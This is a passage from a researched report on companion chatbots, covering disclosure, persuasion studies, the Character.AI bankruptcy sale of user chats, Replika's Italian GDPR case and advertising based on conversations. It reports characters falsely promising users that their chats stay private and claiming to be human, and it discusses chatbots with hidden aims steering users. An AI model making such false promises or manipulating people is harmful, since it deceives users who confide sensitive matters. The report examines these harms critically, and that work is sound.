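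Age and party affiliation may also be the wrong data for tailoring messages. Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, argue that tailoring should work only on characteristics that matter to the person, and that personality and moral values are better candidates than demographics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. A long chat history full of worries and quarrels reveals much more about these traits than a demographic survey.

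However, a model that relies on a chat history has to guess what sort of person the user is, and wrong guesses can backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. Zaman and Garimella's study suggests that models would often guess wrong.

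### Chatbots that remember

The most direct test of the worry about disclosure would use what people had told a chatbot. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), came close. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no information about the user.

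People felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, but the version that remembered them did not make them feel any closer. Afterwards, they did a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Those who had used the version with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those whose chatbot had no information about them. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027), but the researchers had not planned that comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

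The chatbot's memory may have led people to disclose more. People in every group made more personal statements as the week went on, and the number rose faster with memory. They averaged 3.3 statements per session with memory and 3.0 without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their own ratings of how much they had shared did not differ, so they may not have noticed any difference. The direction matches Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, in which an assistant's use of its memory prompted users to reveal more.

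After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the one with no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That cannot explain the result for the version with memory, which had nothing stored on the first day. A better explanation, given in a footnote in the paper, is that the personalised chatbots also had different instructions.

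This experiment shows that memory does not automatically make people more compliant. It did not test what a manipulator could do with the same summaries, because the chatbot had no hidden aim and its advice was meant to help.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, mainly varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a bond with the user, whereas Akbulut and colleagues varied what information the chatbot had. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers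 separately varied whether the chatbot had memory and whether people discussed emotional topics or politics with it.

| Weekly rating (0–100) | Effect of a chatbot that seeks a relationship, compared with one that avoids it | Effect of emotional topics, compared with politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

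The friendlier versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. Reliance is the rating closest to influence, because it covers acting on the chatbot's advice as well as wanting to discuss problems with it. A friendlier manner raised it only slightly, less than the subject of the conversation affected it. The same was true of comfort with disclosure, which was already high in every group, at an average of 68.

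People became most attached to a moderately friendly version of the chatbot, and the friendliest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment.

The friendlier versions became less appealing over the month, while people grew sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a version that sought a relationship instead of one that avoided it, one more person would show this pattern.

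Memory had little effect here as well, although people clearly noticed it. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool. People rated friendly versions without memory 13 points more personalised than unfriendly ones, so a warm manner can apparently make people feel known by a system that has stored nothing about them.

### The gap between disclosure and manipulation

Experiments have established several of the steps from disclosure to manipulation. The trials of data-collecting chatbots showed that chatbots can get people to reveal personal information. A chatbot with a hidden aim can steer people towards worse choices. An AI that people mistake for a human can gain their trust, and perhaps their compliance, through a week of friendly messages.

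The claim that disclosed information makes steering more effective is still an inference. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion by models that had only a few facts to use, whereas Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot had people's own disclosures but was not set up to manipulate them. A direct test would give two groups the same manipulative chatbot and let it use the real history of only one group. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that researchers have rarely studied influence over repeated interactions or measured the psychological processes behind it.

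Developers are already building systems that connect the two. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI for selling insurance whose memory stores an estimate of how persuadable each customer persona is, the discounts the customer asked for, and which concessions worked. Unlike age or gender, this data describes how a customer responds to a sales pitch, and it accumulates with every conversation. The design shows what a seller could do with a chatbot's memory, but it isn't evidence that the system sways real customers.

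Persuasion experiments also don't measure how personal details help a manipulator choose targets, because they assign people to a chatbot at random. A trafficking victim forced to work in a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue with that person. Even if such details didn't make messages more persuasive, they would still help criminals find people who were lonely and had money.

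### Benefits for lonely users

Trusting an AI companion can also help the user. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Changes in loneliness, social isolation and depression differed significantly between the two groups, and users said the robot gave them company and helped restore their routine. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports that people aged 75 and over felt significantly less lonely after using an Amazon Alexa device.

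Not every trial has found a benefit. In the first of these reviews, some users of another care robot had lower loneliness scores, but the changes were not statistically significant. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes the evidence as strongest for structured therapeutic chatbots, which can reduce symptoms in the short term, and as emerging at best for the claim that companions relieve loneliness. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* notes that research on companions relies more on users' own accounts and observed behaviour than on randomised trials.

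Kirk and colleagues' trial, the largest of these tests, found no discernible benefit to emotional or social health from a month with a chatbot that sought a relationship. People's moods improved during conversations, but the improvement shrank over the weeks. The participants represented the general population, however, so averaging might have hidden a benefit confined to very lonely people. A large survey of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, fits that explanation. It linked companion use to greater well-being, most strongly among the loneliest people.

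The same paper cites other research that associates lower well-being with intensive companion use, high self-disclosure and little support from other people. Unhappy people may use companions more and tell them more, so the association does not prove that disclosure harms them. But it suggests that the people with the most to gain from a companion may also give it the most information and have the fewest friends to warn them if something seems wrong.

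## Character.AI: private conversations in a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI is a companion app where people talk to characters such as film heroes, celebrities and self-described therapists. Other users created many of these characters. On 12 October 2026 the company behind the app, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. It has since chosen a buyer for the app, and the sale would include users' chat histories. The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

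When a chatbot company is sold privately, the terms normally stay secret. In bankruptcy, the company has to file its contracts with the court, so outsiders can compare what it told users about their privacy with what the buyer agreed to.

### What the characters told users

Some characters assured users that their conversations were private. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, quoted such replies in a court filing on 27 October. One character called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission, as Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

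The Trustee also drew on an earlier filing in which state attorneys general quoted characters' answers to the question "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" One answer, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), was "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

No character could keep that promise, because the language model playing it has no control over the company's servers or contracts. The model writes replies that suit the character, and a discreet character would plausibly promise discretion. The quoted replies don't show that anyone at the company told the characters to promise secrecy, whereas the reciprocal chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial was instructed to make such promises.

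Characters make other false claims about themselves. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. Character.AI's Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Few users would believe that, but a promise of confidentiality is easier to believe because real therapists and doctors make the same promise and usually keep it.

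Character.AI's privacy policy dated 1 July 2026 said that the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, acquisition or sale of its assets. The policy also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

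A lawyer could reconcile the two statements by reading one as covering a sale of the whole business and the other a sale of data alone, but an ordinary reader might see a contradiction. The attorneys general say the company promised to "never sell" users' data, as Constantin reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). That promise is somewhat broader than the sentence about monetary consideration.

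The Trustee called the policy ambiguous because it mentions disclosing personal information but not transferring or selling it. The Trustee also noted that the company updated the policy while it was apparently trying to sell its assets, and asked the company to explain what earlier versions had said and how it had told users about the changes. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 did so under an earlier version. The timing doesn't prove that the company added the clause with a sale in mind, since such clauses are common and OpenAI's policy has one too.

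### How bankruptcy law treats personal data

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company that can't pay its debts keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character Technologies had more than $50 million of debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At least seven families had also sued it over suicides or mental harm they attributed to its chatbots. Smalley says these lawsuits hastened the company's decline.

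The company is selling assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows sales "free and clear" of old debts and claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale usually begins with an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. Others can outbid it at an auction, and a judge then decides whether to approve the winning deal.

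Creditors want a high price, and restrictions on what a buyer can do with users' chats would probably lower it. Most users have no lawyer in the case to argue for those restrictions.

Congress added some protection in 2005, after a dispute over an online toy shop called Toysmart. The shop had promised never to share its customers' details, then tried to sell them when it collapsed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sued it for deception.

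Under the resulting rule, a company whose privacy policy prohibits transferring personally identifiable information to outsiders can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, and only if it finds that nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws.

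The ombudsman is an independent adviser who can tell the judge what users might lose or gain from a sale and how to reduce the harm. The judge doesn't have to follow the advice.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, it applies to the policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy, so the July version counts even if users confided under an older one. Second, its definition of personally identifiable information centres on details such as names, addresses and card numbers, and it is less clear how far it covers an account of someone's depression.

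### Nine conditions and an ombudsman

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice setting out nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, lists several of them:

- effective age checks
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
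- no training of models on chats beyond what users had consented to
- advertising opt-outs that cover a user's whole account and not just one device

The notice was a warning, not yet an objection. The states were worried partly because some existing protections were voluntary. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A buyer could reverse such measures, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out.

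In the 27 October filing, the Trustee argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without an ombudsman. The company replied that the law did not require one because its policy already permitted the sale, but that it would agree to an appointment "under appropriate circumstances". On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not yet require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news summary that cites the legal news service MLex.

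By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment. Oregon's justice department announced in Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. Her review covers any proposed sale of user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets. Because the order includes chat data, she can examine the conversations whether or not they meet the Code's definition of personally identifiable information.

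### The opening bid

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain other assets. The Trustee said this deal did not appear to include users' personal data.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose bid worried regulators, was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character Technologies chose it as the opening bidder for the rest of the business, at $10 million. The package included the app, the AI models, users' chats and the accounts with advertising networks, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026).

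A template contract that Character Technologies had filed on 5 November contained none of the states' nine conditions, as Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The contract that the two companies signed on 16 November said more about users, but much of it protected the buyer. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) describes its main terms:

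- The court's order must let chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- The order must find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes.
- The order must not impose obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted.
- Character Technologies makes statements about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these lapse at closing.
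- The buyer does not commit to any privacy or safety rules afterwards.

Sellers' statements commonly lapse at closing, so that term is less worrying than it sounds. The last term is more serious for users because the contract would not protect them from a new use of their chats, even if everything the seller said about consent was accurate.

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, including those with therapist characters. According to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026), its letter also raised the possibility of model deletion, in which a company must destroy models built with improperly obtained data. That remedy is relevant because the buyer would get the models as well as the chats.

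### The objection by 42 attorneys general

On 23 November a larger coalition of 42 attorneys general formally objected. By their count, the sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors.

These figures count accounts, and one person can have several. The larger figure seems to come from a lawsuit by Kentucky, which cited company records of 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The number of regular users is disputed. The Trustee put it at about 12 million a month worldwide, and the states' October notice at more than 20 million. The count of minors depends on the ages users declared, so it misses children who claimed to be adults.

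The Illinois Attorney General says that each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and that the company gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Some conversations were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and others were sexually explicit. A buyer could see, or often work out, who had said these things. According to the Trustee's filing, users spend about two hours a day on the app, so some histories must be very long.

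The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. It could also pass the data to an affiliate or a new owner without telling users or the court. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, refuse the proposed terms and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

They did not get the first of these. Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the judge accepted the opening bid that week on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, and that the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Regulators now know whom to hold responsible for the data, but disclosing the investor's name does not limit what the investor can do with the data.

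### The auction and the company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid. The company announced on 2 December that the offer was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar per US account, and the buyer also gets the brand, the app and the models. Disney won its licence and other assets for $20 million.

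In the same announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company rejected reports that it was selling users' data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs was acquiring Character.AI to keep running it, and that user information would move with the platform so that people would have uninterrupted access to their accounts, characters and chat histories. According to the company, the terms of the deal excluded the accounts of users under 18 and any associated data. It said the buyer was committed to maintaining its high standards of safety and privacy.

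| | Position in November | Company's statement on 2 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults' chats | Transfer without further consent | Transfer so that users keep their accounts |
| Minors' accounts | More than 2.1 million in the sale, according to the states | None transfer |
| Privacy rules after the sale | No commitment by the buyer in the contract | Buyer is "committed" to high standards |

The company has a good point about the purpose of the sale. Many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years, and a buyer that wants to run the app needs the accounts. Smalley gives a clearer example of a data sale, Google's offer of $10 million to the bankrupt Spirit Airlines for employees' personal data to train models.

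But a buyer could keep every account open and still train new models on old conversations or use them to target advertisements. A limit on such uses would protect users, but the November contract contained none. In its announcement, the company describes a commitment by the buyer but does not say whether the final contract makes it enforceable.

Excluding minors' chats from the sale would answer one of the states' most serious objections, but its value depends on how the company identifies minors. If it relies on declared ages, it would transfer the chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult. The announcement also leaves unclear what would happen to chats that a user wrote at 16 if that user is now an adult. The excluded chats would remain on the old company's servers after the sale, and the announcement includes no plan for them.

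The judge has not yet ruled. He can approve the sale, refuse it or ask for changes, and the company expects to close by about 31 December if he approves. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform. The judge might therefore be able to demand stronger privacy terms and still get creditors some money, though he can't force either bidder to accept those terms.

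### The 23andMe precedent

The best-known comparison is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Like Character.AI's privacy policy, 23andMe's allowed the company to transfer customer data in a sale. State attorneys general objected, and the court appointed an ombudsman. In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data.

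The 23andMe case suggests that a court will allow a sale of very sensitive data over regulators' objections if the buyer accepts conditions. It is a weaker guide to how Character.AI's buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will behave. Customers could judge Wojcicki by her years running 23andMe, but Smirks and Pangs was less than three weeks old when it won the auction.

Customers who sent saliva to 23andMe knew the company would analyse and store it, whereas some Character.AI users had heard from the product that nobody else would see what they wrote. Both kinds of data expose other people, such as relatives or a spouse.

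Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a seller should at least need customers to opt in before passing their data to a buyer. She expects a buyer to inherit the old privacy policy but says it could offer users incentives to accept a new one. The attorneys general are less optimistic, since they read the November terms as freeing the buyer from the policy. An opt-in would also reduce the value of the database, because many former users would never answer the email asking for consent. European data-protection law has stricter consent rules, but applying it to companion apps has also been difficult.

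### Whether a character's promise binds anyone

A human therapist who promises confidentiality is bound by professional rules and privacy laws, and a patient can complain to a licensing board or sue if the therapist breaks that promise. A character called "therapist" has no licence that a board could revoke, and the company's contract with the user is in its terms and privacy policy. A user could argue that the character's promise became part of that contract, but written terms often state that they are the whole agreement.

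Consumer-deception law offers a better route. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. State laws are broadly similar. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, so it would not matter that no employee wrote the words.

"Just between you and me" appears to meet much of this test. The statement was untrue if the company could pass the chat to a buyer. It also mattered, because someone who asks whether a chatbot will share their secrets is probably deciding whether to tell it any.

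The company could argue that no reasonable person relies on a fictional character for legal information. That defence is strong when the character is Oscar Wilde but weak when it presents itself as a psychologist, especially if the user is 15. The company could also point to its privacy policy, but the FTC has generally held that small print does not cure a more prominent misleading claim.

It could also deny that the character's words were its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and people have more reason to rely on an airline's help page than on a role-playing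 app.

American regulators have begun to use deception law against Character.AI. *AG Chronicles September 2025* (2025) reports that Texas opened an investigation in 2025 into Meta and Character.AI over what it called "deceptive AI-generated mental health services". In January 2026 Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). According to FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the suit accuses the company of repurposing users' data after the fact to train its model and of concealing how it used children's data. Those claims concern what the company did and failed to disclose, so they would not settle whether a character's own promise of secrecy counts as deception.

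Winning such a case might not help users much. A fine against a bankrupt company competes with other creditors' claims, and Smirks and Pangs wants a ruling that it is not liable for past chats. A court order restricting the data would help users more, so the attorneys general are contesting the terms of the sale now. They argue that bankruptcy does not exempt a company from privacy law, including the federal ban on sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

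In the Toysmart case, the FTC agreed to a settlement that would have let the shop sell its customer list only as part of the whole business, and only to a buyer in a related market that would follow the original privacy promise. Many states still objected, and no such buyer took the list. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

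## Replika, advertising and the limits of user consent

Replika is a companion app that lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In 2023 its American maker, Luka, argued that users who spontaneously told the app sensitive things had given explicit consent to the use of that information. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, reports this argument in its decision against the company, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). By that reasoning, a chatbot that gets users to confide more sensitive information also gets their consent to use it.

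The authority penalised Luka for other reasons and has not ruled on the argument.

### The Italian case against Replika

On 2 February 2023, after press reports about the app, the authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. In June the authority agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, including that Luka show users an updated privacy policy before they registered and give them an easy way to object to the use of their data or have it erased.

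In its final decision in April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI* (2025), published that May. The fine was for how Replika operated on the day of the original order, and it rested on three findings.

The first concerned legal grounds. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with them or the company's "legitimate interests". In Replika's policy, Luka said only that it processed data when the service required it, when the user had consented or when the law otherwise allowed it. Luka did not specify which ground applied to which use, and it gave none for using conversations to develop the language model. The ground matters to users because they can withdraw consent and can object to a use based on legitimate interests, but they usually have to stop using the service to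 get out of a contract.

The privacy policy also failed to inform people. It was available only in English, gave no storage period, and told children under 13 not to use the app but did not say that it was for adults only. It stated that anyone using the service consented to having their information transferred to the United States. Luka later told the Garante that no transfer took place, so the Garante called the statement misleading.

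Luka said that it did not "transfer" users' data, but also that it stored the data on Amazon's servers in the United States. Both statements could be true, because the GDPR's rules on transfers generally apply when one organisation passes data to another, and Luka collected the data directly from users. An Italian user who read that there was no "transfer" could therefore wrongly conclude that her messages were not in the United States, even if the notice was legally correct.

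The third finding was that Replika had no age checks. It asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were children. Luka added a date-of-birth check after the 2023 order, but the authority found it easy to evade. A user the app had turned away could try again in a private browsing window with a different email address. A child who had registered with a false date could later enter the real one and keep the account. If a user said they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

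The authority dropped a charge about children's consent. It reasoned that Luka had no duty to find a legal ground for processing children's data because the company did not officially offer Replika to them, even though nothing had kept them from using it.

Luka had relied mainly on grounds other than consent. It told the authority that its contract with users covered the conversations and that its legitimate interests covered model development. It said that for development it used people's reactions to replies, their satisfaction ratings and short snippets of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. The authority left the validity of both grounds to a separate investigation, which it opened in 2025. The Replika decision therefore establishes that a company must say which ground it is using, but does not settle whether someone who is attached to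 a chatbot can validly consent.

Luka has appealed, and one issue may be whether the Italian authority had the power to act. Luka claimed to have an office in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge, but it supplied no company name, address or documents, and the Italian authority rejected the claim.

That kind of argument has since succeeded for OpenAI. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a fine over ChatGPT that the Garante had imposed in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which is temporarily off the authority's website. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, reports that the court held the Garante lost its power over the case once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized. The article finds this reasoning unpersuasive. Luka would need much better evidence of its Dutch office than it offered in 2023 to benefit from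 the ruling.

### What valid consent requires

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what a person wants. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a company relies on consent to use especially sensitive information, such as health, religion or sex life, that consent must be explicit. In their guidance, European regulators interpret this as requiring an express statement.

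Luka argues as though telling the chatbot something means agreeing to what the company does with it. A man who tells Replika that he is depressed has chosen to share that with the chatbot. He has not said whether Luka may keep the message for ten years or use it to improve a model, just as a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor has not agreed to appear in a textbook. The man may not know that Luka could keep or use his message in these ways.

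Emotional attachment makes it harder to meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be "freely given". According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. For someone attached to a companion chatbot, that detriment could be losing it. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika, and several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about its collecting too much. Such users would find it hard to reject new terms if doing so closed their account. The pressure could be especially strong when a company is sold, as with Character.AI, because a user may have to accept the new owner's terms to keep an old character.

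Attachment can also make people less informed, because it changes who they think is listening. One interviewee considered Replika more private than a human friend because there was no risk of "someone like her telling somebody". Another was happy for the companion to share their conversations "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", although the company, not the companion, decides whether to share them.

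But people who are attached to a companion can still decide for themselves. Most of the interviewees knew that a company ran the companion, and some distrusted the company. The GDPR does not treat affection as a reason to disregard someone's consent, and a rule that did would deny devoted users choices that casual users could make. A company could relieve much of the pressure to consent by asking for permission on a plain settings page instead of through the character, asking about each use of their data separately, and letting people keep the companion if they refuse.

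### Advertising based on conversations

Luka told the Italian authority that it did not use conversations for advertising. Two much larger companies have since begun to.

Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and the following month began testing labelled advertisements below the chatbot's answers.

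| Terms at launch | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What helps choose the advertisement | Text and voice conversations with the assistant, along with activity on Meta's other services | The subject of the conversation and, with personalisation on, past chats and responses to earlier advertisements |
| What the company excludes | Religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and union membership | Advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and all advertisements for users under 18 |
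| What users can refuse | They can adjust their advertising preferences, but cannot use the assistant and opt out | They can turn off personalisation, and can avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages |
| Where it applies | Not in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea | The United States first |

Meta presented its change as an extension of what it already did with likes and follows. OpenAI said that advertising would help pay for free access and would not influence the chatbot's answers, and that advertisers would not see conversations. Its 2026 privacy policy still allows personalised advertisements and still promises that advertisers will not see conversations.

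American privacy and consumer groups urged the Federal Trade Commission to stop Meta's plan. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as its advertising test began, argued in the *New York Times* that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships because they believed it had no ulterior motive. She warned that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. The experiments on personalised persuasion partly support her concern, but they do not show that past disclosures make advertisements more effective.

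OpenAI's terms give users more control than Meta's. But both companies' exclusions depend on recognising a sensitive subject, and many revealing conversations do not look sensitive. The woman who stopped taking her antidepressants would probably see no advertisement next to that message, but she might see one a week later when she asks about one-bedroom flats, although that question could be just as revealing about her marriage.

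A company that keeps conversations from advertisers can still reveal some personal information, though less, through the way it targets advertisements. If it showed a lender's advertisement only to people who had discussed their debts, the lender would know that everyone who clicked on it had discussed theirs.

Meta's exclusion of the European Union reflects the stricter law there. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another case that Meta could not rely on its contract with users or its legitimate interests to justify personalised advertising, which in practice left consent as the legal basis. The court added that users must be able to refuse data uses the service does not need and still use the service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. Americans who use Meta AI have no comparable right under federal law.

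### Utah's limits on mental-health chatbots

Utah went further for mental-health chatbots. H.B. 452, which took effect in May 2025, bars the companies that supply them from selling or sharing what users type. It has narrow exceptions, such as passing health information to a user's doctor with the user's consent, or to contractors that the chatbot needs to work.

The company also may not use what someone types to decide whether to show them an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. If the chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, it must identify the promotion as an advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The state can seek fines of up to $2,500 for each violation.

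Users cannot waive these limits by ticking a box. Under the GDPR, a therapy app could try to obtain valid consent to advertising based on users' messages, and a regulator would then have to examine how the app had asked. Utah prohibits this use of messages however well the company asks, so nobody needs to work out whether an attached or distressed user understood the request. The drawback is that a user who would gladly accept targeted advertisements in return for a cheaper service cannot do so.

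The law's main weakness is its scope. It covers a chatbot only if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. That probably excludes ChatGPT and Meta AI, even when someone tells them about a panic attack. Replika is a harder case because users can make their companion a therapist and, according to the Italian decision, the app was presented as able to reduce anxiety and teach coping skills. The law also does not stop a company from training its own models on the conversations.

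### Warnings before a message leaves the screen

A privacy policy reaches people when they register, often months before they type anything they might regret, but a warning inside the chat can reach them as they type it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested such a warning on ten computer science students at an American university.

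The students used a copy of ChatGPT's interface connected to GPT-4o. Each had two sessions of up to 80 minutes, with tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts. The researchers encouraged the students to treat the invented personal details in the documents as real, and did not tell them that the study was about privacy.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, street address, date of birth or social security number. The panel held back the message and listed the details it had found. The student could replace each one with a label such as "[SSN]", swap it for a fake or make it vaguer, for example by keeping only the year of a birth date. The panel also had shortcuts to settings for stopping the company from training on chats and turning off the chatbot's memory, but students could ignore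 all of these options and send the message unchanged.

| Number of students, out of ten, who | Without the panel | With the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced details with labels, fakes or vaguer versions | 0 | 8 |
| Cut out some details by hand | 1 | 4 |
| Changed a privacy setting | 0 | 5 |

The settings had been available in the first session too, behind the profile icon, but nobody had looked for them.

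The change is large, but the study has no control group. Everyone did the session without the panel first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice alone seems unlikely to have made eight people start hiding details that none of them had hidden a few days earlier. A bigger question is whether they would keep hiding them, since people might start dismissing a warning without reading it if it appears with every email.

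Students hid details when doing so was easy and did not make the answer worse. One kept people's names in a batch of emails because the summaries needed them. Another avoided fake names because using them would have meant changing them all back. The students also learned what might count as sensitive, and one was surprised to see a date of birth on the list.

The researchers had designed the panel to ignore health and financial details, to see whether students would protect these themselves. Only one student tried to. Four others noticed such details, including a bank account number, or realised that the panel might have missed some, but did nothing about them.

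A follow-up paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), reports what ten students, apparently the same ones, wrote about privacy before and after the sessions. At least a week before the first session, all ten said they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out, but eight made no effort to do so in that session. They evidently knew what to do but did not think of it while they were busy with a task.

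At least a week after the second session, all ten participants mentioned hiding individual details, compared with three before the study. They remembered the technique, but Hadi Nezhad and colleagues did not check whether they used it.

### What redaction cannot hide

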